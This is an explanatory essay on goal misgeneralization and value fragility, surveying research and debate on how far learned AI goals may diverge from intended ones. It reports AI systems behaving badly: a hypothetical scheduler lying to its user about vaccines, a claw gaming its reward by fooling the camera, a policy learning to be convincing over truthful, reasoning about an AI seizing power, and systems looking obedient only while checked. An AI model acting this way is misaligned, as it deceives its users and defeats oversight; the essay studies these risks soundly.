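# Slightly wrong and grossly wrong goals in capable AI systems

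## Two ways to measure how wrong a learned goal is

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training feedback was correct. It is a central topic in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people want. Researchers in the field broadly accept that a trained system can end up with a goal somewhat different from the intended one. They disagree about how different such goals are likely to be, and about whether a small difference would do much harm once a very capable system acted on it.

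### How training leaves the goal open

Developers give a modern AI system its goals through training, rather than by writing them as rules. They start with a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure scores the network's outputs and adjusts the parameters to produce outputs that score better. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, a number that a reward function assigns to what happens when the system acts in an environment. Training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely, and it produces a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions. The intended goal is what the designers wanted this policy to pursue. The learned goal is the one that best describes what the policy competently pursues, including in situations that did not come up in training.

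The procedure uses only scores. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that it selects for low training error and for fit with the system's inductive biases, which are the built-in tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to favor some solutions, often simple ones, over others. It does not select for whether a goal is desirable. On this account, even if a very capable system understands what its developers intended, that understanding does not lead training to make what they intended the system's goal.

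*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem using two settings of a network's parameters that both score well on all the training data but behave differently on some input outside it. The data doesn't determine which setting the network learns, so the result depends on inductive biases and on chance, such as the network's random starting values.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse that earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The intended goal is "go to the cheese", while "go to the corner" is a proxy goal, meaning one that coincides with the intended goal in training but can diverge from it later. When the cheese is in the corner, every policy that is best for the proxy is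 also best for the intended goal, so training in that maze gives no signal against the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such a maze non-distinguishing.

They also prove that the wrong goal can survive training if the exceptions are rare enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses nothing in the non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 in each of the others. If those others make up a share α of training, its average loss is at most α, so training may stop at this mouse whenever α ≤ ε. For instance, if ε is 0.02 and the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of mazes, the mouse loses at most 0.01 on average, which is within the tolerance. The mouse can do much worse after a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. If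 95% of the new mazes have the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each of them by ignoring it, its average loss exceeds 0.76.

The theorem shows that training can end with this mouse. It doesn't show how likely this is, because it doesn't account for inductive bias. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) offer a guess about the likelihood in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they rest on simpler features or because they bring reward more often along the way. Their analogy is evolution, which selected for number of descendants but produced humans who care more about food and love. In their best-known experiment, an agent trained on the game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level kept running right when the coin was elsewhere.

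### Wrong reward, wrong goal, plain incompetence

Sometimes the feedback itself is wrong, which researchers call specification gaming or reward misspecification. Ngo and colleagues describe a case in which people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it looked like a grasp. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization by applying the training reward to the bad behaviour. The claw scores high because people rewarded what looked like a grasp, while the mouse sitting in an empty corner scores low because the reward was correct and the mouse is pursuing something else.

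Shah and colleagues sort the same ground with three objectives, which they nickname wishes, blueprint and behaviour: what the designers had in mind, what they built into the scoring, and what best describes the system's conduct. A faulty reward is a gap between wishes and blueprint. Goal misgeneralization is a gap between blueprint and behaviour. (Many researchers call the two problems outer and inner alignment.)

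Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to tell which gap is present. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculated that the tuning had mostly used innocent questions, for which giving an informative answer also met the intended goal, so the model learned to give informative answers instead of learning the intended goal. But OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they may well have preferred answers that gave the advice. In that case, the reward was wrong and the model had learned it correctly. Shah and colleagues did not determine which explanation was right.

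A wrong reward can also cause the other fault, a wrong learned goal. Ngo and colleagues argue that if supervisors keep assigning reward based on false beliefs, a policy may come to pursue being convincing instead of being truthful. This is not goal misgeneralization as defined here, which requires correct feedback. The distinction matters little for estimating the damage, which depends on the goal and not on how the policy learned it.

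An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues examined an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order and had trained alongside an expert partner that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, even though its observations included its past reward. It scored well below zero, while standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

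Greater skill can make things worse. Ngo and colleagues explain why using a policy with two parts: a model that predicts the results of its actions, and a learned estimate of how much reward each result is worth. Better predictions make the policy more competent, but if the reward estimate is biased, they also make it plan more effectively toward the wrong outcomes.

### Two published definitions

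Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a policy earning low reward in a new environment while still acting like a goal-directed agent. To test whether a policy is goal-directed, they compare how probable its path τ would be if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function and if it came from a "device", a fixed rule with no goal behind it. The policy counts as goal-directed if, on average, the agent explanation makes the path more probable, or $p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked reliably to the goal's former location was an agent, compared with about 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a single route and moved at random once off it. They concede that the method is hard to apply more widely, because someone has to choose a prior over possible goals and the computation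 becomes intractable in large environments.

Shah and colleagues drop the restriction to reinforcement learning and add the requirement that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, by which they mean that a little tuning or a better prompt would quickly get it to perform the task well. Its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. Their definition doesn't require a goal stored inside the network, or anything like a desire.

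The definitions give different results for a mouse that walks briskly to the corner but would have to start almost from scratch to learn to find cheese anywhere else. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, and Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. The difference is slight for most purposes. It matters more for the rest of this subject that both definitions sort cases into yes and no, without measuring how wrong the learned goal is.

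### Close as an idea, close in its results

A learned goal can be compared with the intended one by conceptual closeness or by outcome closeness, and people who argue about misaligned AI regularly switch between them. Conceptual closeness is how alike two goals are as descriptions or ideas. A learned goal is a near miss if it is close to the intended goal in this sense but not the same, and a gross miss if it shares little with it. Outcome closeness is how well the results of pursuing one goal score by the standard of the other, and it can change depending on which goal is pursued and which is the standard. Someone who tries to win at chess without cheating does tolerably well by the standard of "win at chess", but someone who simply tries to win may do terribly by the standard of "win at chess without cheating".

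Two toy cases show how weakly the two measures are related. Suppose that everything people care about depends on one number x between 0 and 10, that the ideal value is 4, and that the true loss is the squared distance $(x-4)^2$. A system that has learned the target as 4.1, and pursues it perfectly, sets x to 4.1, and the loss is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. A second system has the correct target of 4, but one symbol in the written description of its goal is wrong, a flipped sign that makes it maximize the squared distance instead of minimizing it. It sets x to 10, and the loss is 36, the highest possible in that range.

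Both cases are based on *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal that treats neither as typical. It predicts that, among the approximate descriptions of human values an AI system might realistically end up with, a non-trivial fraction would lead to catastrophe under plausible amounts of optimization and a non-trivial fraction would turn out well.

How reassuring the first case is depends on its numbers. If small departures matter a great deal, so that the loss is multiplied by 10,000, the same error of 0.1 gives a loss of 100. With the original loss, if a thousand separate quantities are each off by 0.1, the total loss is 10. In the second case, the flipped sign is a tiny edit in algebra, but hardly anyone would call "make people comfortable" and "make people uncomfortable" similar ideas. How close two goals are conceptually depends on the language used to describe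 them, and there is no agreed language.

A stricter kind of closeness does come with a guarantee. If the wrong scoring function never differs from the right one by more than ε on any outcome the system can reach, then perfectly optimizing the wrong one gives a result at most 2ε worse than the true best. This is because the wrong function can score its top-scoring outcome at most ε too high and the true best at most ε too low. But the guarantee requires the functions to be close on every reachable outcome, and the corner and the cheese score alike across nearly all of training and very differently elsewhere. A more capable system can also reach more outcomes, and the two functions may not be as close on the new ones.

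A goal can be near to or far from the intended one in its description and in its results, and everyday examples cover all four combinations. A thermostat set to 21.1 degrees when its owner wanted 21 is near on both measures. A rent payment with one wrong digit in the account number is near in description but far in results, because the money goes to a stranger. A bus driver who cares only about finishing his shift on time has a goal very different from getting his passengers home, but he still gets them home, at least until he notices that he would finish sooner if he stopped picking them up. A house-sitter who took the job for the wine cellar and neglects the cat is far off on both measures.

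The bus driver example shows that the outcome closeness of two goals can change with circumstances. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical case with the same structure, but with a learned goal that is only slightly wrong. An AI scheduler learns its job before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user Alice always meets her friends in restaurants, and it acquires the goal of booking restaurants instead of booking whatever she prefers. As long as she prefers restaurants, nobody could tell the two goals apart. When the pandemic arrives and Alice asks for a video call, the scheduler talks her out of it by telling her something false about vaccines. The outcomes now differ, even though the two goals are as similar as they were before.

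### Fragile to what?

This dependence on circumstances has confused the debate over value fragility, the claim that strongly optimizing a slightly wrong set of values yields a future of little worth. People tend to treat the claim as simply true or false. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has objected that fragility measures how sensitive the quality of the outcome is to an initial change, given some process that leads from one to the other. A claim that values are fragile is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what changes, by how much, and under what process.

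Each of the three can change the answer. Disturbing the training of a system that is learning what people value is different from editing the formula inside a system that already maximizes one. The size of the change depends heavily on the scale used to measure it, as the flipped sign shows. The process also matters. If the flipped-sign system starts at x = 5 and can move x by only half a unit, it ends at 5.5 with a loss of 2.25, whereas the unrestrained version reached a loss of 36. The process includes the system's surroundings. Turner suggests that if recommender systems, the software that picks what people see online, had arrived in a society already good at managing the effects of machine learning, their flaws would have taken away less of that society's control over its own future.

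This explains how two people can agree completely about an error and still disagree about fragility. One pictures an AI system that takes control quickly, with its values fixed from then on, while the other pictures systems that gain influence slowly as people keep correcting them. One could instead include the process in the scale, by counting two goals as close only if they similarly rank the futures that a given process can reach. That makes the question tidier, but someone still has to specify the process.

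We therefore need to estimate both how far learned goals differ from the intended ones and how much harm a difference of a given size does once a capable system acts on it, because either estimate is of little use without the other.

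## The view that a slightly wrong goal loses almost everything

The best-known case for value fragility is *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals, and what he calls metamorals, reliably and in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people criticize and revise their morals.

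Some people find this demand narrow-minded. They imagine a galaxy full of minds unlike ours, all finding great value in their own pursuits, and see no reason to tie those minds to human tastes. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome such a galaxy, and that it is what the future looks like if things go right. But he doesn't think it would come about by itself, because the wish for a strange and varied universe is also a human value. If nothing with power holds that value, nothing will work to bring such a universe about, and he expects a dull one instead, such as a universe full of paperclips.

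### A mind that never gets bored

Yudkowsky's main example is a mind that has almost all human values but never gets bored of doing the same thing over and over. He expects it to find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. In a second case, a mind cares about the feelings people enjoy but not about what the feelings refer to, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. In a third, a mind makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. He says he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible.

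Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored the way humans do, even though boredom is useful. An agent that doesn't know which option is best faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because trying several options takes time it could have spent on the best one so far. He thinks most possible agents that maximize something would explore only as much as was efficient and then mostly repeat the best option they had found. People go on wanting novelty for its own sake, which he attributes to evolution having turned a means of reproducing into an end. If he is right, a mind without human boredom would not be making a mistake by its own standards, and would have no reason to correct itself.

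The essay contains little more argument than this. Yudkowsky writes that a full defence would require revisiting three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and that he will just state the conclusion.

### Small errors or crude ones

Since each of these minds lacks only one thing, many readers conclude that small errors are fatal. Yudkowsky has encouraged this reading. He has compared a goal system that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of ten digits right, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the person the caller wanted. *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quotes another passage in which Yudkowsky imagines an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and claims that the value an AI system creates from it "falls off rapidly" as the description mutates.

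Others think Yudkowsky was arguing against crude specifications. The central claim of *Value is Fragile* is about futures that lack any detailed inheritance from human values, and its standard bad ending, a future of paperclips, comes from a grossly wrong goal. In a 2011 paper, he complained that people new to the problem often propose a single moral value as sufficient. One reader took this to mean that a simple definition of "good" is a gross error because human values are complicated, and that nothing follows about slight errors.

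The essay supports a view in between. Yudkowsky writes that more than one possible single blow would destroy all value, but that not every one would. Each of his three cases removes a whole component of value, and as Carlsmith notes, the researcher Katja Grace has objected that these are rather specific ways of being slightly different. In the phone-number passage, Yudkowsky also considers aliens whose boredom is much weaker than ours instead of absent, which is still a large change. He thinks they might replay one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours.

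Another reader answered the phone-number comparison by comparing values to a phone book. Someone who loses one digit of a number can't make the call, but someone who loses one number from a phone book still has the rest. Suppose a set of values has twenty parts, each worth 1 if a future satisfies it and 0 if not, and an AI system neglects one of them. The future keeps 95% of its value if the total is the sum of the parts, and none if it is their product. Multiplying seems right for consciousness, at least to people who think a universe with nobody to experience it might as well not exist, but wrong for a fondness for snorkelling. Yudkowsky once tried to name the qualities whose loss would forfeit most of the future's value, an exercise he called a fool's errand, and put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top.

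*Value is Fragile* makes a reasonable case that leaving out certain parts of human values would be disastrous, but it gives much less reason to think that getting every part slightly wrong would be disastrous too.

### Fragility between any two agents

Elsewhere, Carlsmith has stated value fragility in a way that isn't specific to human values. He says that if two agents, A and B, have slightly different values on reflection, then by default we should expect a future optimized very intensely for A's values to be quite low in value by B's standards. An agent's values on reflection are the ones it would endorse after resolving its own conflicts and confusions. Carlsmith concedes that this concept has serious problems but mostly sets them aside.

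He separates this from a claim he calls extremely non-convergent reflection. Under that claim, two agents who start with slightly different desires and ethical convictions will still have at least somewhat different values after reflection.

Either claim could be true without the other. People and AI systems with very different starting points might all arrive at the same values on reflection, even if optimizing hard for any other values would be terrible. Or reflection might lead them to different values, but ones whose ideal futures are all fairly good by one another's standards. If both claims are true, a small difference in psychology is enough to make one agent's ideal future nearly worthless to another. Carlsmith calls this combination real-world divergence.

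This suggests two ways a slightly wrong goal in an AI system might still turn out well. Reflection could make the system's values converge with ours, or the future it considers ideal could be good enough by our standards anyway. The first requires the system to reflect before it acts, because the values it would have reached later don't help us if it has already filled the universe with paperclips.

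Under Carlsmith's definition, if we would find the AI system's ideal future worthless, the system would also find ours worthless. He thinks this matters most when seizing power would be difficult, because a system that expects almost nothing from a human-run future has more reason to take the risk. If seizing power were easy and the system had no objection to the means, fragility would hardly affect the decision, because even a system that expected a human-run future to provide 99% of what it wanted could take over for the last 1%.

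### Why small differences might grow

The usual explanation for value fragility is that "the tails come apart", meaning that two measures can agree closely across ordinary cases and still reach their highest values in very different places. Applied to optimization, this idea is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimize for it.

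Carlsmith gives roughly this argument. An agent has a slightly wrong measure of value. Among the options it can reach at first, this measure correlates with the right one, so the agent does well by both. As it grows more powerful, it searches a much larger space of options, where the correlation breaks down. A top score on the wrong measure then gives no information about the score on the right one. We should expect the winning option to be about as good as one picked at random from the whole space, and a random arrangement of matter and energy is worth nothing to us.

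The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through several stations and then split toward opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all approve of charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. He thinks they agree because they fitted their systems to the same everyday cases. He suggests that at the extremes the utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer would have everyone sing songs of praise in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

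*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives a more sober example, using three theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only conscious experience counts. Others add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and a third group thinks what counts is getting what one wants. Today all three groups would give a poor family much the same help, because money, education and health are useful on every theory. They agree only because people have so few options. A civilization that could design new kinds of minds could create beings in permanent bliss with no knowledge or friends, or beings with all their wishes granted and hardly any pleasant experience.

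These examples show that two measures can stop agreeing about what is best. Value fragility also requires that the best option by one measure be worth almost nothing by the other. Suppose two measures give the same scores, 1, 2 and 3, to the three options within an agent's reach. The agent then becomes more powerful and takes a new option that scores 10 on the first measure. If that option scores 4 on the second, the agent has still improved things by both measures, although another new option might have scored 10 on the second. If it scores 0 on the second, the agent has lost everything by that measure. The measures diverge at high scores in both cases, but only the second case is value fragility.

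Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, and says it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved theorems about this for particular kinds of proxy. Alex Turner, who objected that claims of fragility leave out the process, has suggested a simple reason to expect scores near 0. A decent world by human standards takes resources, and an agent with most other goals would do better to spend them on something else.

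Turner's reason works well for paperclips, since human welfare contributes nothing to making them, but it is weaker when the goals overlap. A system with a slightly wrong definition of happiness would spend its resources on something related to happiness, and whether the result was closer to 4 or to 0 would depend on the details of the definition. Carlsmith worries that people who always picture paperclips will find fragility more plausible than they should, because a paperclip goal is very different from human values, not slightly different. He suggests picturing an AI system with slightly odd ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and finds it much less clear how hard that system would have to optimize before its behaviour diverged radically from what we wanted.

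### The same argument applied to people

The argument isn't specific to machines. People's values also differ, and Carlsmith asks why, if the argument is right, humans wouldn't be as dangerous to each other as AI systems would be to us.

Yudkowsky expects an AI system's values to drift as it reflects, because nothing corrects a mind's goals the way wrong predictions correct its false beliefs. He thinks a mind could settle on many different goals that are each consistent. His colleague Nate Soares adds that the first AI minds will be made of mismatched parts, and that their eventual behaviour will depend on exactly how they resolve the conflicts between those parts. Carlsmith replies that this description also fits human minds fairly well.

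Carlsmith gives several examples. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They read the same blogs and think in similar ways, but with unlimited power the first group would aim for universal bliss and the second for an empty universe. Classical utilitarians might then split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each faction would see the others as wasting the universe. In an older example, Bob and Sally are complete egoists who each want good things only for themselves. Some of Carlsmith's friends wouldn't mind endless repetition of the best experience, or a life inside an experience machine. If they still held those views after reflection, they would be no better than paperclip maximizers by the standards of *Value is Fragile*.

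Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that each of us could trust no one else with the future, and perhaps not even our own future selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change our values a little. Carlsmith makes clear that Yudkowsky does not hold this view. Carlsmith does not hold it either, as he thinks many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

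Anyone who agrees with him on that, but still thinks a near miss in an AI system would be fatal, needs a further argument. The usual one is that people would converge on similar values if they reflected. Humans share bodies, genes and brain structure, but nobody has shown that this is enough to make their values converge, and Carlsmith calls the hypothesis strong, convenient and so far undefended. Another possible argument is that people's selfish wants become satiated, leaving their more generous values to decide what happens to the rest of the universe. But anyone who argues this has to explain why developers couldn't give AI systems wants that become satiated in the same way.

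Value fragility could still be true, because human values might be close enough to each other while an AI system's values fall outside the safe range. But "slightly different" would then cover both differences that do little harm and differences that ruin everything, and we couldn't tell from the argument about the tails which are which. History is also a weak test of value fragility, because no person has ever had the power to rearrange the whole reachable universe, and people with different values manage to live together partly because laws, rivals and institutions stop any of them from trying.

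Carlsmith therefore suggests thinking of AI alignment partly as a question about the balance of power. He doesn't find this very reassuring. If several AI systems shared control and one wanted staples while another wanted thumbtacks, their rivalry would do little to help people, who would still need enough power to protect themselves.

A reader of his essay thought that this still proved too much. If adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, then ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, since it reduces each person's share of power. The reader doubted that an Earth with 800 million people would be better for its inhabitants than one with 8 billion, and saw no reason this would change if many of the newcomers were AI systems of roughly human ability. The reader did grant that things could go very badly if the AI systems were warlike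 or naturally formed a coalition against people. This is a good objection to a general fear of minds with different values, but newcomers of roughly human ability have to trade and live with everyone else, whereas the argument about the tails concerns an agent that could do whatever it liked.

### Wonderful futures that miss most of what was possible

Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for the research organization Forethought, make a related claim about futures that people would choose. They argue that most of the likely futures, including many that sound excellent, would miss most of the value humanity could have achieved.

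They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. Extinction counts as 0, and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, counts as 1. A future is worth 0.4 if it is as good as a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction. A mostly-great future is one worth at least 0.5. They admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious on this scale, because it means preferring a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to many wonderful futures, even if those were guaranteed.

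Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, with no war, a restored natural world and very little animal suffering. Even this world could contain a serious moral error that its inhabitants never noticed. Its population might be far too small, if more happy lives make the world better. It might treat conscious digital beings as property. Giving those beings the vote could also be a serious mistake, because they could soon outnumber everyone else and human values could be lost, which would be a catastrophe on some moral views.

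Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them is worth about 0.48, so the first is worth only 7% as much as the second. The size of this gap depends mostly on how the factors combine. If we average them instead of multiplying them, the first future is worth about two thirds as much as the second.

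Besides using the toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask which moral views make a mostly-great future hard to achieve, and find that most do. If value grows in proportion to resources, a mostly-great future has to use most of the resources within reach. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. The resources would also have to go to almost exactly the right use, because they expect the best uses to be far better than nearly all the others.

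Putting a ceiling on value doesn't necessarily prevent large losses. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that value still grows almost in proportion to resources. A low ceiling on humanity's own contribution makes the good things easier to achieve, but then a small amount of bad can greatly reduce the total. Suppose the common-sense utopia, around a single star, is enough to get more than halfway to the ceiling. If bad things count separately and in the same way, one star system's worth of them is enough to keep the total below half the ceiling, even in a civilization that fills every reachable galaxy.

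The view that avoids this subtracts the bad things from the good before applying the ceiling. It strangely implies that a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by a million galaxies of happiness, would be worth no more than extinction, but that adding one common-sense utopia would make the whole future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this view implausible, though someone who finds their own conclusion stranger could reasonably accept it. Their argument also assumes that a moral view can rank every uncertain prospect against every other, which some people deny.

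Even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, they mean something different by "losing almost everything" than Yudkowsky does in *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky has in mind a future that nobody would mourn losing, while Moorhouse and MacAskill also count futures that would be wonderful but fall far short of the best. If an AI system with a slightly wrong goal gave us the common-sense utopia, most people would be delighted, even though it might lose nearly all the achievable value in Moorhouse and MacAskill's sense.

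Hitting a narrow target can still be likely. The sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), uses the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, even if very few goals would be good enough for a powerful AI system, the danger depends on how accurately training can aim for one of them.

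## The view that training produces goals far from the intended ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that developers can barely control which goals training produces. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, would end up with goals so strange that it would hardly matter whether small errors are fatal. They think that even well-meaning developers with a good goal in mind would fail to get it into the system, so their argument doesn't depend on a careless developer choosing a bad goal or a criminal getting hold of the technology. They consider the preferences that come out of training practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

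Proponents of this view are confident that training will miss the intended goals, though they can't predict which goals it will produce. *IABIED Book Review*, a long assessment of the book and its critics (the letters are the book's initials), compares this to a lottery, where someone who has no idea which number will win can still be confident of losing. The comparison works if acceptable goals are a tiny share of the possible ones and if training selects from the possible goals more or less blindly. Value fragility bears on the first condition, and most of the dispute over the book is about the second.

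### Drives that happened to score well

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Training adjusts a network's parameters until its behaviour scores well, and nobody has to understand what produces the behaviour. They expect the behaviour to come from a tangle of drives that each happened to improve the score.

The book gives the example of an imaginary chatbot called Mink, which a company trains to delight its users and keep them paying. Training favours whatever drives lead Mink to write delightful text. Delighted users partly satisfy those drives, much as berries satisfy a person's taste for sweetness without being the sweetest food possible. Once Mink is powerful enough to have other options, it looks for something that satisfies its drives more fully. This might be a conversation made of meaningless word fragments. No user typed anything like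 that during training, so Mink was never trained to avoid it. Mink would then replace humanity with puppets that produce such text.

Mink could do this without hating anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to care about human happiness roughly as much as people care about keeping a prime number of pebbles in every house. They add that at least one of its many preferences would probably be open-ended, so it could always use more matter and energy.

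Some evidence for the tangle of drives comes from real systems. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests that much of the misbehaviour of current models comes from "a kludge of motivations that perform well in training", though it offers this as speculation and doesn't see coherent misaligned goals behind the misbehaviour.

Mink's taste for gibberish is a guess. The closest case researchers have observed is probably that of image classifiers, networks that label pictures. People can usually find images, called adversarial examples, that a classifier labels differently than a person would. A network can therefore agree with people about ordinary inputs and disagree sharply about unusual ones. Unlike a classifier, for which people had to find these images, Mink would search for such inputs itself.

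### From energy-rich food to sucralose

The book's main support for this account is human evolution. In one of its stories, two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. The first reasons that natural selection favours only survival and reproduction, so humans will care only about those, eating only what nourishes them and having sex only to have children. The second, who turns out to be right, expects humans to have many drives that went along with reproduction in the past, such as enjoying tasty food and caring for loved ones, and to keep following these drives after they find out what selection favoured.

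The human taste for sweetness is an example. Early humans who ate energy-rich food were more likely to survive and have children. Sweet foods were usually rich in energy, so selection favoured a taste for sweetness. Much later, chemists made sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no calories, and people now drink diet soda sweetened with it. If we treat eating energy-rich food as the intended goal, sweetness is the proxy goal and the arrival of sucralose is the distribution shift. Our ancestors never encountered sucralose, so selection could not act against a taste for it.

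Selection favoured energy-rich food only because eating it helped people reproduce. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by a reader with a background in social science and national security, points out that where food is plentiful, a love of sugar can lead to obesity, which harms health and fertility. Switching to sucralose is therefore a failure if the goal was to get energy, but may be a modest success if the goal was to have descendants. Contraception is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares, since it directly separates sex from having children.

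Another reader thought that morality was evidence against this view. Moral feelings evolved well before human intelligence, and intelligent people could have looked for a moral version of sucralose, something that feels altruistic but helps nobody. They do enjoy a few harmless substitutes, such as virtual pets, but mostly they have worked hard to extend their old principles to choices far more complex than those the principles evolved for. The reader also noted that humans still eat plenty of calories and have plenty of children.

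Evolution shows that a powerful selection process can produce minds that don't care about what it selected for. In this case the resulting goals were grossly wrong, because liking sweet things has almost nothing in common conceptually with wanting descendants. But evolution is a single case, and it is a guide to AI systems only if training works enough like natural selection.

### Whether training is like evolution

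Reviewers who know the field disagree about how well the book handles this. The mostly favourable *I enjoyed most of IABIED* calls the book's exploration of the evolution analogy excellent. In a comment on *A review of Nina Panickssery's review*, Nina Panickssery says people in Yudkowsky and Soares's camp rely too much on analogies and neglect the evidence from modern machine learning. She considers the risk far lower than they do, but not trivial.

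The usual objection is that natural selection shapes minds much less precisely than gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, while natural selection can change a mind only by changing the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns during life. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* and *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, both discussed in *IABIED Book Review*, make this point. The second concludes that we should look at how people acquire values while growing up instead of how the species evolved.

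*IABIED Book Review* replies that one common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, does resemble evolution. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. The reward model corresponds to the genome, which fixes what a person finds rewarding before any learning starts. The resemblance is partial because the second stage still adjusts the language model's own parameters, and developers who dislike the result can correct the reward model and train again.

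Raising children can also fail to instill the intended values. A staff member at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has compared AI training to the rules that parents and schools impose. Many children learn to look obedient whenever adults check on them, then show quite different values once they leave home. The staff member warns against taking the comparison too literally, since it suggests deliberate deception, which the argument doesn't need. The comparison is also weak evidence that training produces alien goals, because children who disappoint their parents still end up with recognizably human values.

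### Breeding for friendliness

Before the book came out, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had argued that natural selection is a weak analogy because people can deliberately shape how they train AI systems. He thinks animal breeding would be a better one. If someone bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction and shutdown, he expects they would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until abilities were very far beyond today's. Yudkowsky called Christiano's post a solid contribution overall, but a critic of the book later complained that its chapter on the subject didn't answer Christiano's argument.

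The MIRI staff member offered an answer, while warning that Yudkowsky and Soares might not fully share it. Tigers are bright orange in a green forest because their prey can't easily tell the two colours apart, and selection acted only on how visible tigers were to prey. Developers would likewise shape an AI system only in the respects they know how to test, and it could become very strange in others. Dog breeders also have the advantage of starting with a familiar animal that varies in fairly predictable ways. Even so, they couldn't give pugs and bulldogs the looks they wanted without also giving them trouble breathing.

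One participant in the same discussion replied that training gives developers far more control than breeding does, because they can choose billions of examples of how the network should respond to different inputs. Nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English, but language models learned to write it. On this view, the danger is that developers don't know which examples would lead to the behaviour they want.

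The MIRI side agrees that developers don't know this, and thinks that anyone who wants to build a superintelligence has to show that they know it. This narrows the disagreement quite a lot. Christiano's comparison gives a reason to expect that careful training could work over a wide range of abilities, and the tiger analogy a reason to expect surprises where nobody is looking. We can't learn from either analogy how many important traits developers would fail to test.

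### Whether training is a lottery

The MIRI staff member also argued that many different internal designs behave properly in training, and that most of them don't resemble what the programmers had in mind. This counting argument is close to the lottery comparison. *Counting arguments provide no evidence of AI doom*, another essay that *IABIED Book Review* covers, answers with an example from statistics. Infinitely many curves pass exactly through any set of data points, and almost all of them are useless for predicting new points. If we only counted curves, we would expect large neural networks to memorize their training data and fail on everything else, but in practice they often do well on new data.

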